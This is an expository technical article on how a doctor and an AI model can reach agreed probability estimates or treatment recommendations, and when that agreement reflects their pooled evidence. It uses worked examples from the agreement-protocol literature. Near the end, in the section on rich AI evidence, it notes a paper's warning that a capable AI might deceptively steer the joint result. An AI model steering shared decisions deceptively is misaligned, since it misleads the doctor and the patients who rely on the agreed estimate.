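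### What an auditor can certify

Suppose an auditor receives the transcripts, with every number exchanged and every patient's outcome, but none of the evidence behind the numbers. The auditor can count how many conversations ended with the two numbers within ε of each other and how long they took. The auditor can also check whether the exchange helped, without any theorem, by comparing the average error of the opening numbers with that of the agreed ones.

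The auditor can also test conversation calibration if there are enough cases. Sorting a thousand patients into 100 groups leaves about ten in each. In a group of ten where the true rate is 50%, chance alone will produce an observed rate of 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, about a third of the time.

The transcripts may even be enough to prove that the agreed belief left out information they contain. This is the case if patients with the same last two numbers turn out to be ill at different rates depending on how the conversation opened. Conversation calibration permits this because it depends only on the last two numbers.

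Neither term of the error identity can be negative, so a low error also limits the part due to failed aggregation. If the agreed beliefs have an average error of 0.02, failed aggregation accounts for at most 0.02, provided that the agreed belief depends only on the parties' joint evidence. An auditor can then certify, without seeing that evidence, that the parties came close to the pooled-information posterior.

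A high error remains ambiguous however long the record is. If both parties say 1/2 for every patient and half of the patients are ill, the records have the same distribution whether the evidence works like the two coins or has no bearing on the disease, so no statistical test can tell the two cases apart.

Without the patients' data, the auditor also can't tell whether an agreed 30% is right for every patient or averages a group at 10% with a group at 50%. The transcripts can't show what the doctor would have said without hearing the model first. To find that out, the hospital would have to ask the doctor to write down an estimate before the conversation.

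## Two medical tests: when agreement does reach the pooled posterior

Unlike in the two-coin example, a single exchange of estimates pools all the evidence when two tests have unrelated errors. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and each test is correct for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy patients. The tests are conditionally independent given disease status, so one result carries no information about the other among ill patients or among healthy patients. The doctor has the first result and the model has the second. Both know how accurate the tests are and who has which result.

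Bayes' rule is simplest here in odds form. A positive result is four times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 4, and a negative result divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 1. One positive result raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and two raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. One positive and one negative result leave them at 1 to 1.

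| Results | Share of patients | Pooled-information posterior M | Average squared error of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 34% | 0.94 | 0.055 |
| Both negative | 34% | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| In conflict | 32% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The doctor announces 0.80 after a positive result and 0.20 after a negative one, so the model can infer the result from the number. The model combines this result with its own and announces M. The doctor can then infer the model's result too, and they agree.

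The average squared error is 0.25 before any test, 0.16 with one result and about 0.118 with both. Since the agreed belief equals M, all of the 0.118 is irreducible error. More conversation can't lower it, but a third test could. About two thirds of it comes from patients whose results conflict.

Kong and Schoenebeck show that one round is enough for any number of parties with any amount of evidence, provided that the evidence is independent given the outcome. Each party's evidence then multiplies the odds by a factor that the others can work out from the announced probability, without knowing how many tests it is based on.

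### Averaging opinions and adding evidence

When both tests are positive, the doctor and the model would each say 0.80 if asked separately. A hospital might treat the matching numbers as a consensus and record 0.80, but the correct probability given both results is 0.94. Both opinions start from 1/2 but use different evidence, so averaging them averages the evidence instead of combining it.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains the difference using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a party's estimate is the prior plus a term for the strength of its evidence. Each positive test contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. If the tests are conditionally independent, their contributions add up to 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. Averaging the contributions instead gives 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80.

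Averaging is correct if both parties have seen the same test, since the second opinion then adds nothing. The two possible mistakes have different costs:

| | Correct method | Average squared error | Other method | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent tests | Add the evidence | 0.118 | Average the opinions | 0.131 |
| The same test seen twice | Average the opinions | 0.160 | Add the evidence | 0.180 |

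Averaging two independent opinions wastes some of the evidence, but it still does better than either party alone. Counting one test twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect, is worse than ignoring the other party. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this mistake can make a person's decisions worse with AI help than without it.

Real evidence usually overlaps in part, so the best weight is between averaging and adding. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that on real forecasts, a good rule is to add the forecasters' log-odds updates, each weighted by 2 divided by the number of forecasters. With ten forecasters, each update gets a weight of one fifth. With two, each gets full weight, which would be too confident for a doctor and a model that have read the same chart.

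Evidence can also easily seem conditionally independent when it isn't. Suppose the two people in Aumann's example have each tossed the coin of unknown bias once and seen heads, so each assigns a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, or odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80, but the correct probability is 0.75. The two tosses are independent given the bias, but the result of the next toss doesn't reveal the bias, so they are still correlated given that result.

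Disease severity can have the same effect. If severe cases trigger both tests and mild cases trigger neither, the results are correlated among ill patients, even if the laboratories are unconnected.

### Kong and Schoenebeck's proof

When the evidence is conditionally independent, the parties can also use a cruder protocol than stating exact probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the protocol brings them close to consensus, little evidence can remain unused.

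Kong and Schoenebeck measure the value of evidence in bits. A 50:50 question has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and an 80:20 question has about 0.72. One of the 80% tests therefore provides 0.28 bits of information about the disease. The two together provide 0.46 bits, less than twice as much. This property is called sub-additivity, and it always holds for conditionally independent evidence.

To see why, let X₁ and X₂ be the two results and write I(X₁; Y) for the information that X₁ provides about Y. A vertical bar means "when this is already known". The information in both results is that of the first plus whatever the second adds:

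I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁).

The next step is an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(X₂; Y) − I(X₂; Y | X₁) = I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | Y).

The left side is the value that the second result loses once the first is known. The right side is the information the two results carry about each other, minus the information they would still carry about each other if the outcome were known. Conditional independence makes the second term zero. The remaining term, I(X₁; X₂), can't be negative, so the second result never gains value from the first. For the two tests, this term is 0.10 bits, the difference between 0.56 and 0.46.

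The signs are reversed for the two coins. The coins carry no information about each other, but once Y is known, either coin determines the other. The right side is 0 − 1, so learning the first coin raises the information the second gives about Y from 0 bits to 1 bit.

The proof also has to hold during a conversation. Each message depends only on the speaker's own evidence and earlier messages, so it narrows down what that speaker might have seen without linking it to anyone else's evidence. The parties' evidence therefore stays conditionally independent after any exchange, and sub-additivity still applies.

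Suppose that at some point in the conversation, each of n parties has at most ε bits left to add to what a listener could already infer. By sub-additivity, all their remaining evidence together adds at most nε bits, which is 0.02 bits for two parties with ε = 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, failed aggregation then contributes at most about 0.007 to the squared error.

Here ε limits how much information each party could still add, whereas in ε-agreement it limits the distance between their estimates. The bound holds for any protocol, including Aaronson's, in which the parties send "low", "medium" or "high". The theorem needs its assumption, because in the two-coin example each party has exactly 0 bits to add, yet a full bit remains unaggregated.

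### Diminishing returns on every rectangle

Frongillo and colleagues use a different condition, which allows the parties' evidence to overlap. The possible combinations of evidence can be laid out in a table, with a row for each thing the doctor might have seen and a column for each thing the model might have seen. Since every message depends only on the speaker's own evidence and earlier messages, it can rule out whole rows or whole columns but never a single cell. The remaining cells form a rectangle, meaning some set of rows crossed with some set of columns.

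Within a rectangle, let d be the doctor's estimate, q the model's, and o that of an outsider who knows only the conversation so far. The evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes if, for every possible rectangle,

E[(Y − q)²] − E[(Y − M)²] ≤ E[(Y − o)²] − E[(Y − d)²],

with all averages taken over the cases in that rectangle. On the left, the first term is the model's error and the second is the error it would have if it also learned the doctor's evidence. Their difference is the value of the doctor's evidence to the model. On the right, the outsider's error minus the doctor's is the value of the same evidence to the outsider. The condition therefore requires that the doctor's evidence never be worth more to the model than to someone with no evidence of their own.

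Here are the terms for the full table, before anyone has spoken:

| | Model's error | Error of M | Outsider's error | Doctor's error | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, half of patients ill | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.042 | 0.090 |
| Two coins | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two tests, 1% of patients ill | 0.009684 | 0.009077 | 0.009900 | 0.009684 | 0.000607 | 0.000216 |

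The two tests satisfy the condition when half of the patients are ill, and the two coins violate it badly. A looser condition, called weak substitutes, requires the inequality only for the full table. This isn't enough, because in the shared-coin example the full table satisfies the inequality, but once the coin is known, the remaining rectangle has the two-coin structure.

In the last row of the table, the tests are as accurate as before and still conditionally independent, but they are complements because the disease is rare. One positive result raises the probability from 1% to 4%, and a second raises it to 14%. Under squared error, the larger second step counts far more than the first. One exchange of estimates still reaches M, so rectangle substitutes is sufficient but not necessary for successful aggregation.

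Conversely, evidence can satisfy rectangle substitutes without being conditionally independent. If the doctor and the model receive the result of the same imperfect test, the second copy adds no information, so the inequality always holds, but the two results are perfectly correlated among ill patients.

So whether evidence counts as substitutes depends on how errors are scored. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove that, under definitions that also consider partial disclosure, as this one does, evidence counts as substitutes for every decision problem only in the trivial case where each party alone already has the pooled-information posterior. They also show that conditionally independent evidence always counts as substitutes if the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. That fits Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem, which measures evidence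 in bits.

The original two tests, with half of patients ill, can also become complements when only the decision changes. Suppose a risky treatment is worth giving only if the probability of disease is above 90%. A single positive result raises the probability to 80%, which is too low to justify treatment, so one test alone has no value for this decision. Two positive results raise it to 94%, which is high enough.

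### From close estimates to the pooled posterior

The proof that agreement implies accuracy under rectangle substitutes is easiest to follow when the doctor and the model always agree exactly. If the model's estimate is, say, 0.7, the doctor's finding must be one that leads the doctor to estimate 0.7 too. Someone who knew only this would gain nothing from learning which finding it was, because the doctor's estimate is 0.7 for all of them. By the rectangle substitutes condition, learning the finding wouldn't improve the model's estimate either, so that estimate must already be M.

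When the doctor and the model agree only approximately, Frongillo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into N slices, each at most 2/N wide, and group the doctor's findings by slice. Findings in the same slice no longer lead to exactly the same estimate, which introduces an error of at most 4/N². The two estimates may also fall on either side of a boundary, so the model's estimate doesn't always identify the doctor's slice. With well-chosen boundaries, this second error is at most 2N√g, where g is the average squared gap between the estimates. More slices reduce the first error but increase the second. Setting N to g^(−1/6) makes the total at most 6g^(1/3).

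In this paper, ε-agreement means that a quarter of g is at most ε. Theorem 3.1 then states that each party's average squared distance from M is at most

10ε^(1/3).

The cube root makes this a weak guarantee in practice. If the doctor and the model typically differ by 0.1, then ε is 0.0025 and the bound is 1.36, but a squared error can't exceed 1. Even without the theorem, a party that updates correctly from a correct prior has an average squared distance from M of at most 0.25. The theorem improves on that only when the typical gap is below about 0.8 percentage points, and it guarantees 0.01 only when the gap is down to about 0.006 percentage points.

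The gap is also an average over all patients. If both estimates are 0.80 for one patient but would have been far apart for others, the match is not ε-agreement in this sense.

The same paper has a much stronger result for a simpler procedure. Both parties round their first estimates to the nearest 5% and exchange them. If they then update correctly, the average squared distance between each party's new estimate and M is at most 0.0025. All the findings that produce the same rounded number lead to estimates within 0.05 of each other, so learning the detail lost in rounding would reduce an outsider's average squared error by at most 0.05². Under the rectangle substitutes condition, it would reduce the other party's error by no more than that. Rounding to 5% therefore loses little under this condition, whereas it destroyed all the evidence in the example with two slightly biased coins.

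A weaker bound holds for evidence that nearly satisfies the condition. If the inequality fails by at most δ, averaged over any division of the table into rectangles, the bound becomes 10ε^(1/3) + δ. The value of δ is only 0.0004 for the two tests and the rare disease, but it is 0.25 for the two coins, which is exactly what the parties lose by not pooling their evidence.

### The same evidence in a prediction market

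Suppose a prediction market pays for each revision of the shared probability according to how much it raises the log of the probability given to the actual outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a trader's expected payment for an honest revision equals the information the revision adds. In a market on one of the clinic's patients, the first trader with a test result earns 0.28 bits on average and the second earns 0.18. Near-consensus means no trader can expect to earn more than ε by revising the probability. If the evidence is conditionally independent, n traders at near-consensus could add at most nε of information in total by sharing all their evidence.

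Traders can also choose when to reveal what they know, which honest parties in an agreement protocol don't do. A trader with one of the two test results earns 0.28 bits by trading early, but only 0.18 by waiting until the other result is public. Chen and Waggoner show more generally that if the evidence satisfies a strict version of what they call strong substitutes, traders reveal it essentially at their first opportunity in every equilibrium. If the evidence does not satisfy strong substitutes, some order of trading has no such equilibrium. With strict strong complements, traders hold back as long as they can.

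These results assume that different evidence always leads to different estimates, which excludes two perfectly fair coins. Ostrovsky's 2012 paper addresses that problem by excluding assets for which, under some prior, all traders have the same estimate even though their combined evidence would change it. He proves that for all other assets, the price converges to the pooled value in every equilibrium, even if traders are strategic. Frongillo and colleagues point out that this condition, too, can be seen as one under which agreement implies accuracy.

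### Could a hospital check the conditions?

A hospital that wanted to rely on these theorems would need to know how the doctor's evidence, the model's evidence and the disease vary together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the difficulty with a patient who has taken five tests. One test may be more likely to give a false positive when another does, while others may complement each other by detecting different subtypes of the disease. Someone who knew all these relationships could compute the right probability, but the data needed to estimate them often don't exist.

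Rectangle substitutes is especially hard to check directly. If the doctor could have ten different findings and the model ten different outputs, there are more than a million rectangles. A real examination or medical image has far more than ten possible versions, most of which will never occur twice.

Conditional independence is easier to test, though the test can only refute it. The hospital would have the doctor record an estimate before seeing the model's, then compare the two estimates separately among patients who turned out to be ill and those who turned out healthy. If the estimates rise and fall together within either group, the underlying evidence isn't conditionally independent. If they don't, the evidence may still be conditionally dependent, as in the two-coin case, where both estimates are always 1/2 and so show no correlation.

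Suitable data exist for chest X-rays. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) uses Collab-CXR, a public dataset in which radiologists assess cases with and without AI predictions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports that the dataset covers 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays. In one of its designs, 159 radiologists each read 15 cases with neither AI help nor the patient's clinical history, giving 2,385 readings. Comparing these readings with the AI's probabilities would be a reasonable test, but a limited one because the AI gives only one probability per patient for each condition, however many radiologists read the image.

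Conditional independence would probably fail that test, because the radiologist and the AI are looking at the same image and a shadow that resembles disease could mislead both. Rectangle substitutes allows such overlap, so that condition could still hold, but this isn't guaranteed. Each may also notice something in the image that matters only when combined with what the other notices.

Some violations would show up in hospital records. Suppose that for a quarter of patients, the second of the two 80% tests repeats the first one's result. After two positive results, a doctor and a model that assume independence will still agree on a 0.94 probability of illness, but only 89% of patients with these results will be ill. The hospital can discover this by comparing agreed estimates with outcomes, and then correct the estimate. As in the shared-coin example, this comparison can't reveal unused complementary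 evidence.

Even if the evidence meets the conditions, the doctor has to use the model's number properly. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found in 2023 that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap with their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve their performance.

A hospital that can't verify either condition has no grounds for treating agreement as proof that the evidence was pooled. It can have the doctor and the model share the findings behind their estimates, at least when a decision depends on them. It can also train a predictor on both parties' recorded data and check whether it is more accurate than the agreed estimates. If it is, the estimates left out usable evidence, but even if it isn't, they may still have missed something that this kind of predictor can't detect.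 The weak learning condition has the same limitation because it concerns only a chosen family of prediction rules.

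## Matching the best model of a chosen kind on both parties' data

A hospital that can't check how the doctor's and the model's evidence fit together can still aim for more than agreement. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues start from a benchmark class, a chosen family of prediction rules that use both parties' data. Their main example is linear rules, which multiply each piece of data by a fixed weight and add the results. They prove that the doctor and the model can predict about as well as the best rule in the class by exchanging only predictions, without seeing each other's data.

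How close this brings the agreed belief a to the pooled-information posterior M depends on the class. Let h be the prediction of its best rule. Applying the error identity to a and to h, and subtracting, gives

E[(M − a)²] = E[(M − h)²] + (error of a − error of h).

The theorem limits only the difference in brackets. If a does as well as h, then a is as close to M as h is, but h may be far from M.

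### A reading with an unknown offset

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease that raises a lab reading from 0 to 1. The lab's device is faulty and adds 1 to the reading for a random half of the patients. The doctor sees the final reading, which is 0, 1 or 2. The model receives only the device's log, which shows whether this patient's offset was 0 or 1. The outcome Y equals the final reading minus the offset, so a linear rule on both parties' data makes no errors.

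Alone, the doctor would give half the reading (0, 1/2 or 1) as the estimate, with an average squared error of 1/8. The model alone would always estimate 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/4.

Predictions have no *external regret* to a class if their total squared error is no higher than that of the best single rule in the class, chosen in hindsight. The doctor's estimates have no external regret to the linear rules that use only the reading, or to those that use only the offset. Their regret to the linear rules that use both is 1/8 per patient, which the protocol is meant to remove.

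*Swap regret* is a stricter test because it allows a different rule for each predicted value. The patients for whom the doctor says 1/2 all have a reading of 1, so they are ill exactly when the offset is 0, and the rule "1 minus the offset" makes no errors on them. The doctor's estimates therefore have swap regret relative to the model's rules.

The doctor can't correct this without the log, so the protocol requires each party to do only what it can with its own data and the messages it receives. A party has no *conversation swap regret* if, for every pair of numbers v′ and v, its total squared error on the days when it heard v′ and answered v is no higher than that of any single rule applied to its own data.

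In the clinic, the model opens with 1/2 and the doctor replies with half the reading. If the doctor replies 1/2 and the model repeats it, the model has an error of 1/4 on each such day, while the rule "1 minus the offset" has no error. To avoid regret, the model has to use that rule, and its answer then equals Y. Repeating 1/2 would have satisfied conversation calibration, because half of the patients in this group are ill.

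The new condition also rules out two failures that the earlier calibration protocol permitted. In the four-type clinic, the doctor and the model could predict 1/2 for everyone and still be conversation-calibrated. Under the new condition the model would have regret, because its data identify the type 4 patients, who are all ill. Nor could a doctor whose examination reveals with certainty who is ill still defer to an uninformed model.

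### From separate rules to joint rules

Each party's condition involves only rules on its own data. The weak learning condition connects those rules to the joint class. It requires that, on any distribution of cases, whenever some joint rule beats the best constant guess by γ, some rule on one party's data beats it by at least w(γ), where w is a fixed increasing function. The single-party rule's gain can be much smaller than γ.

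Under the weak learning condition, if a sequence of predictions has no swap regret to either party's rules, no joint rule has a lower total error. Suppose one did, and sort the cases by prediction. In at least one group, where every prediction is some number v, the joint rule must have a lower error than predicting v. By the weak learning condition, a rule on one party's data then also has a lower error than predicting v in that group, so the predictions would have swap regret, which contradicts the assumption. Collina and colleagues call this a boosting theorem, after the machine-learning technique of building an accurate predictor from rules that are each only slightly better than guessing.

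Linear rules satisfy the condition because a joint linear rule is the sum of two parts, one for each party's data. If the sum beats the best constant by γ, its covariance with Y is at least γ/2, so one of the parts has a covariance of at least γ/4. Scaling that part down and adding it to the average outcome gives a rule on one party's data that beats the constant by at least γ²/(16C²), where C is the largest size either part can have.

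The limit C on the weights is necessary. If the disease raised the reading by only 0.01 while the offset still added 1, a linear rule on the reading alone would be almost worthless. A joint linear rule could still predict perfectly by subtracting the offset and multiplying the remainder by 100. Without a limit on the weights, the single-party gain could be arbitrarily small compared with the joint one, and no function w would work.

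The square in γ² is also unavoidable, and it weakens the guarantee. If the average swap regret is s, the error can exceed that of the best joint linear rule by up to 8C√s. With C = 1, the hospital would need an average swap regret below about 0.0000016 to guarantee an excess of no more than 0.01.

The boosting argument needs a single sequence of predictions that passes the test against both parties' rules, but each party meets its condition only in its own turns. The protocol handles this with two consecutive rounds whose predictions are nearly the same. If the parties talk for 1,000 rounds a day and their calibration errors are negligible, there is a round in which the estimate moves by less than 0.1 on at least 95% of days. The predictions in that round come close to passing the test against both parties' rules.

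In the earlier protocol, a conversation stopped as soon as the two estimates were close, so the final estimates came from different rounds on different days, and this mixture may not pass either test. The new protocol therefore runs for the same number of rounds every day. Later predictions may have swap regret again, but their average error can rise only slightly, and external regret depends only on that error.

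### The theorem, with and without a prior

Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear rules with bounded weights, which both parties can run. With high probability, the average error of their final predictions exceeds that of the best joint linear rule by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of days grows. This holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary chooses.

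However, the bound on the average excess shrinks very slowly. With the number of rounds the paper suggests, it falls roughly as T^(−1/56), where T is the number of days, so halving it takes 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) times as many days. Real parties may learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't give a hospital a usable number.

The Bayesian version concerns a single patient. If two Bayesians share a correct prior and exchange K estimates, the expected squared error of the last estimate exceeds that of the best joint linear rule by at most order C/K^(1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many estimates. The prior must be correct but can have any form, so the parties' evidence doesn't have to be conditionally independent or substitutes. The parties also don't have to think in terms of linear rules. Collina and colleagues write that they know of no earlier aggregation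 theorem in this literature that holds for every distribution.

If the two Bayesians agree exactly and have nothing more to learn from each other's estimates, a short proof is enough. It uses two properties that Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, rely on in their analysis of networks of learners. Given the doctor's evidence and the conversation, Y − a averages to zero, because a is the doctor's posterior. Y − a is therefore uncorrelated with every function f of the doctor's evidence, and with a itself. Since a is also the model's posterior, Y − a is uncorrelated with every function g of the model's evidence. For any joint rule h = f + g, the cross term then vanishes, as it did in the error identity, leaving

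E[(Y − h)²] = E[(Y − a)²] + E[(a − h)²].

So the agreed belief does at least as well as any sum of two rules, one that uses only the doctor's evidence and one that uses only the model's, whether or not the rules are linear.

### How far the best linear rule is from M

The guarantee is useless in the two-coin example. Y is uncorrelated with each coin, so the best linear rule gives both coins zero weight and always predicts 1/2. The person and the model match that rule from the first day by predicting 1/2, while M makes no errors.

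The hospital could choose a larger class. If x and z are the two coins, coded as 0 or 1, then Y = x + z − 2xz, so a class that also includes the product xz contains a perfect rule. But this class fails the weak learning condition, because the perfect rule gains 1/4 over a constant guess while no rule that uses only one coin gains anything. The class of all possible rules, whose best member is M, fails for the same reason.

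In the four-type clinic, let d be 1 if the examination shows type 1 or 2 and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 if the model's data show type 4 and 0 otherwise. Then M = d/2 + m is a linear rule, so the guarantee does reach M. The remaining error of 1/8 is irreducible. The result is even better in the example with the reading and the offset, because Y itself is a linear rule of the two.

The table gives the average squared error for these cases and two from earlier sections.

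| Case | Best constant | Best joint linear rule | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four-type clinic | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Reading and offset | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ill only if symptom and abnormal lab value are both present | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Two 80% tests, 1% of patients ill | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.0091 |

For the rare disease, the best linear rule achieves only about half of the possible improvement over a constant, because it has to add the same amount for a positive second test whatever the first test showed. A positive second test should raise the estimate by 13 percentage points if the first was positive, but by less than one point if the first was negative.

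In the last two rows, ideal Bayesians who exchange exact estimates would reach M anyway, as earlier sections showed. The theorem limits how badly they can do. They may do much better than that limit, but in the two-coin case they don't.

### What the method cannot do without

Perhaps the parties could skip the conversation and give their separate forecasts to a program that combines them. Collina and colleagues prove that this can fail even when the best predictors for each party and for both together are all linear. The reading and offset case is a rescaled version of their example. The model's separate forecast is always 1/2, so a program that combines the forecasts only learns the reading and can't reduce the error below 1/8. In a conversation, the model can use the offset to interpret the doctor's 1/2. (With outcomes coded as −1 and +1, as in the paper, the error from the reading alone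 should be 1/2. The proof gives it as 1/4, but the conclusion still holds.)

They cite a related 2024 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which shows that any method of combining separate forecasts will sometimes do worse than the worst forecaster alone, unless the method always follows the same forecaster.

The method also depends on the weak learning condition. Suppose a joint rule beats the best constant on some distribution, but no rule that uses only one party's data does. The parties can then repeat that constant forever without swap regret and still have external regret relative to the joint rule. This happens with the two coins when the class includes their product. Other protocols, such as sharing the evidence directly, may still work.

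Requiring each party to have no external regret is not enough to match the best joint linear rule. The paper's example has the same structure as the symptom and lab value case. Suppose the agreed estimate is 1/2 for every patient with the symptom and 0 for everyone else. Its error is 1/8, and no rule that uses only the symptom or only the lab value does better, so neither party has external regret. Yet the best joint linear rule has an error of 1/16, even though it gives patients with neither sign a "probability" of −1/4. The party with the lab value does have swap regret, because among the patients given 1/2, the lab value shows exactly who is ill.

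Collina and colleagues also compare weak learning with a substitutes condition for classes of rules. Under the substitutes condition, the joint gain over a constant prediction is at most the sum of the two parties' separate gains, so at least one party can achieve half of the joint gain alone. Weak learning therefore holds with w(γ) = γ/2.

The weak learning condition does not imply the substitutes condition. In one example that satisfies only the first, the outcome is −1 or +1, one party observes only noise, and the other observes the same noise plus a weak signal. If the noise is ten times as large as the signal and no weight exceeds 1, the best linear rule on both parties' data gains 0.0975, but the best linear rule on the better-informed party's data alone gains only 0.0099.

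Weak learning is therefore the weaker condition, but it also guarantees less. Frongillo and colleagues' rectangle substitutes condition is a property of one particular set of evidence, and when it holds, the parties end up close to M. Weak learning holds for bounded linear rules whatever the evidence, but it guarantees only that the parties match the best linear rule.

### When the AI's evidence is rich

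A radiology model may receive a million pixel values per image. The best linear rule on those pixels and the doctor's findings would probably be much less accurate than a neural network that uses only the image. If the hospital already has such a network, a guarantee of matching the linear rule is worth very little.

The hospital can choose a better benchmark by treating the network's output as one of the model's features. The joint class then includes the network's own prediction, the best linear rule on the doctor's findings, and sums of the two. Matching the best of these means doing at least as well as the network alone, and better if a fixed correction for each of the doctor's findings would help. The theorem covers this case because each party's class can be any family of bounded rules, linear or not, that also contains every scaled-down version of its members, provided that the joint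 class consists of sums of one rule from each party.

Sums still can't capture how a finding changes the meaning of a pattern in the image. With the thyroid tests, for example, the thyroxine level determines whether a high TSH result counts for or against a pituitary cause, so no fixed correction for one result is enough. Richer AI evidence could produce more such combinations, but the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy they would add.

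The doctor's side of the protocol is harder to justify. Collina and colleagues' algorithm needs its party's features as data, so it can't use what a doctor notices but can't easily encode. The doctor would have to meet the condition by unaided judgment, using the findings at least as well as the best rule in the class after every possible message. The paper offers no evidence that people do this. It leaves experiments to later work and suggests starting with AI systems that handle different types of data, such as scans and written notes. It also assumes that both parties are honest, and warns that a capable AI might deceptively steer the result.

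### Chains and networks of learners

Kearns and colleagues study a simpler process in which each agent learns only once. The agent fits a linear regression to its own data and the predictions it receives, then passes on only its prediction. If the doctor and the model each refit a regression every round, their conversation is a chain of such agents, alternating between the doctor's data and the model's.

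A short chain can fail. If an agent with the offset goes first and an agent with the reading goes second, the chain never uses the offset, because the offset doesn't help to predict Y by itself. Adding a third agent with the offset would solve the problem. In general, if every M consecutive agents in a chain of length D together see all the data (M here is a number of agents, not the posterior), the last agent's error exceeds that of the best joint linear rule by at most the order of M/√D.

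Adding agents without adding depth doesn't necessarily help. If many agents report separately to one central agent, the central agent's error can stay above a fixed level even when the reporting agents together hold all the data and a perfect linear rule exists. In experiments on two real datasets, however, Kearns and colleagues found that error fell quickly towards the best model's error as depth increased.

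*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) cites a more precise companion result, that the best possible worst-case rate for such chains is M²/D once they are long enough. For two alternating parties M is 2, so doubling the number of rounds would roughly halve the bound. That is far less than the 64-fold increase in the Bayesian theorem, but the result applies only to parties that fit linear regressions to a known distribution.

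Bateni and colleagues also ask when a network can match the best linear rule exactly. If there are at least three features and each agent sees one feature and one earlier prediction, no network of finite length can do so for every distribution. If each agent sees two earlier predictions, one fixed design works for every distribution. For d features, this design needs on the order of d² agents, and its longest chain has length on the order of d log d.

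None of these networks would help with the two coins, since the best linear rule there is still the constant 1/2. For the rare disease, it would help to pass on log-odds instead of probabilities, as agents predicting a yes-or-no outcome do in another 2026 paper that Bateni and colleagues describe. Conditionally independent evidence adds up exactly in log-odds, so the best rule in the class for the two tests is M itself, however rare the disease is.

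## Agreeing on an action instead of a probability

Doctors usually discuss what to do for a patient rather than the probability of a diagnosis. Collina and colleagues therefore give a second version of their protocol, in which the doctor and the model exchange recommended actions. The maximum number of rounds is lower in this version, but a recommendation carries less information than a probability, so more of the evidence can go unused.

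### Recommendations without numbers

Suppose the only decision is whether to treat a patient. The utility is 1 if the patient is ill and treated or healthy and untreated, and 0 otherwise. Each party privately estimates the probability of disease and recommends the action with the higher expected utility. They are in ε-agreement when each party estimates that the other's recommendation has an expected utility at most ε lower than its own.

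When the parties recommend actions, the calibration condition becomes *decision conversation calibration*, which groups days by the other party's last recommendation and the speaker's reply. The speaker's private estimates must be right on average in each group. With two possible actions, there are only four groups per round, compared with 100 when the parties round their probabilities to ten values. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that lets any existing model meet the condition.

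Suppose that on 100 days the model recommends treatment and the doctor replies that the patient doesn't need it. If the doctor's private estimates on those days average 0.3, then 30 of the patients must be ill. The doctor's reply therefore raises the number of correct decisions from 30 to 70, and average utility by 0.4, which is exactly the gain the doctor expected.

So when a party expects its reply to be better by more than ε, it really is better by more than ε on average. If a share δ of conversations continue after a round for this reason, average utility over all days rises by at least εδ. Utility can't exceed 1, so there can be only about 1/(εδ) such rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of the 1,000 for probabilities. The limit is lower because utility rises in proportion to the size of the disagreement, while squared error falls with its square. (Theorem 5.2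 in the paper states a limit half as large, but its proof counts each round's gain twice.)

Agreeing on an action also requires fewer patients, though still too many to be practical. If the calibration error in each group grows as the square root of the number of cases, about 2.6 million patients are enough to keep it below half of each round's guaranteed gain. Agreeing on a probability required a billion or more.

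The theorem guarantees that the agreed recommendations do at least as well on average as either party's first ones, apart from calibration error. It doesn't compare them with the action the pooled evidence supports. If the decision is a bet on whether the two coins differ, both parties are indifferent. Any fixed rule for breaking ties makes them agree at once, and they win half their bets.

### The three-bit task with probabilities and with actions

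Shi and colleagues compare the two kinds of message on the three-bit task from the section on the two coins, which they call the chained-parity model. If b₁ and b₃ are the first agent's bits, b₂ is the second's, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the pooled-information posterior is

M = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

When the agents exchange probabilities, each message adds the next term of this formula, so the third message is M. The terms are uncorrelated, so each one lowers the expected squared error by the square of its weight:

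0.25 − 0.20² = 0.21

0.21 − 0.15² = 0.1875

0.1875 − 0.10² = 0.1775

The last figure is the irreducible error. Theorem 3.2 in the paper proves the same pattern for any number of bits if different histories always lead to different announcements.

Suppose the agents only say which outcome they would bet on. The first agent bets on Y = 1 if b₁ is +1. The second agent can infer b₁ from this, so its estimate is 0.85 or 0.55, depending on b₂. Both are above one half, so it bets on 1 either way, and the first agent learns nothing about b₂. Since b₃ is useless without b₂, the first agent repeats its bet, and the bets never reveal more than b₁. If b₁ is −1, the same thing happens with bets on 0.

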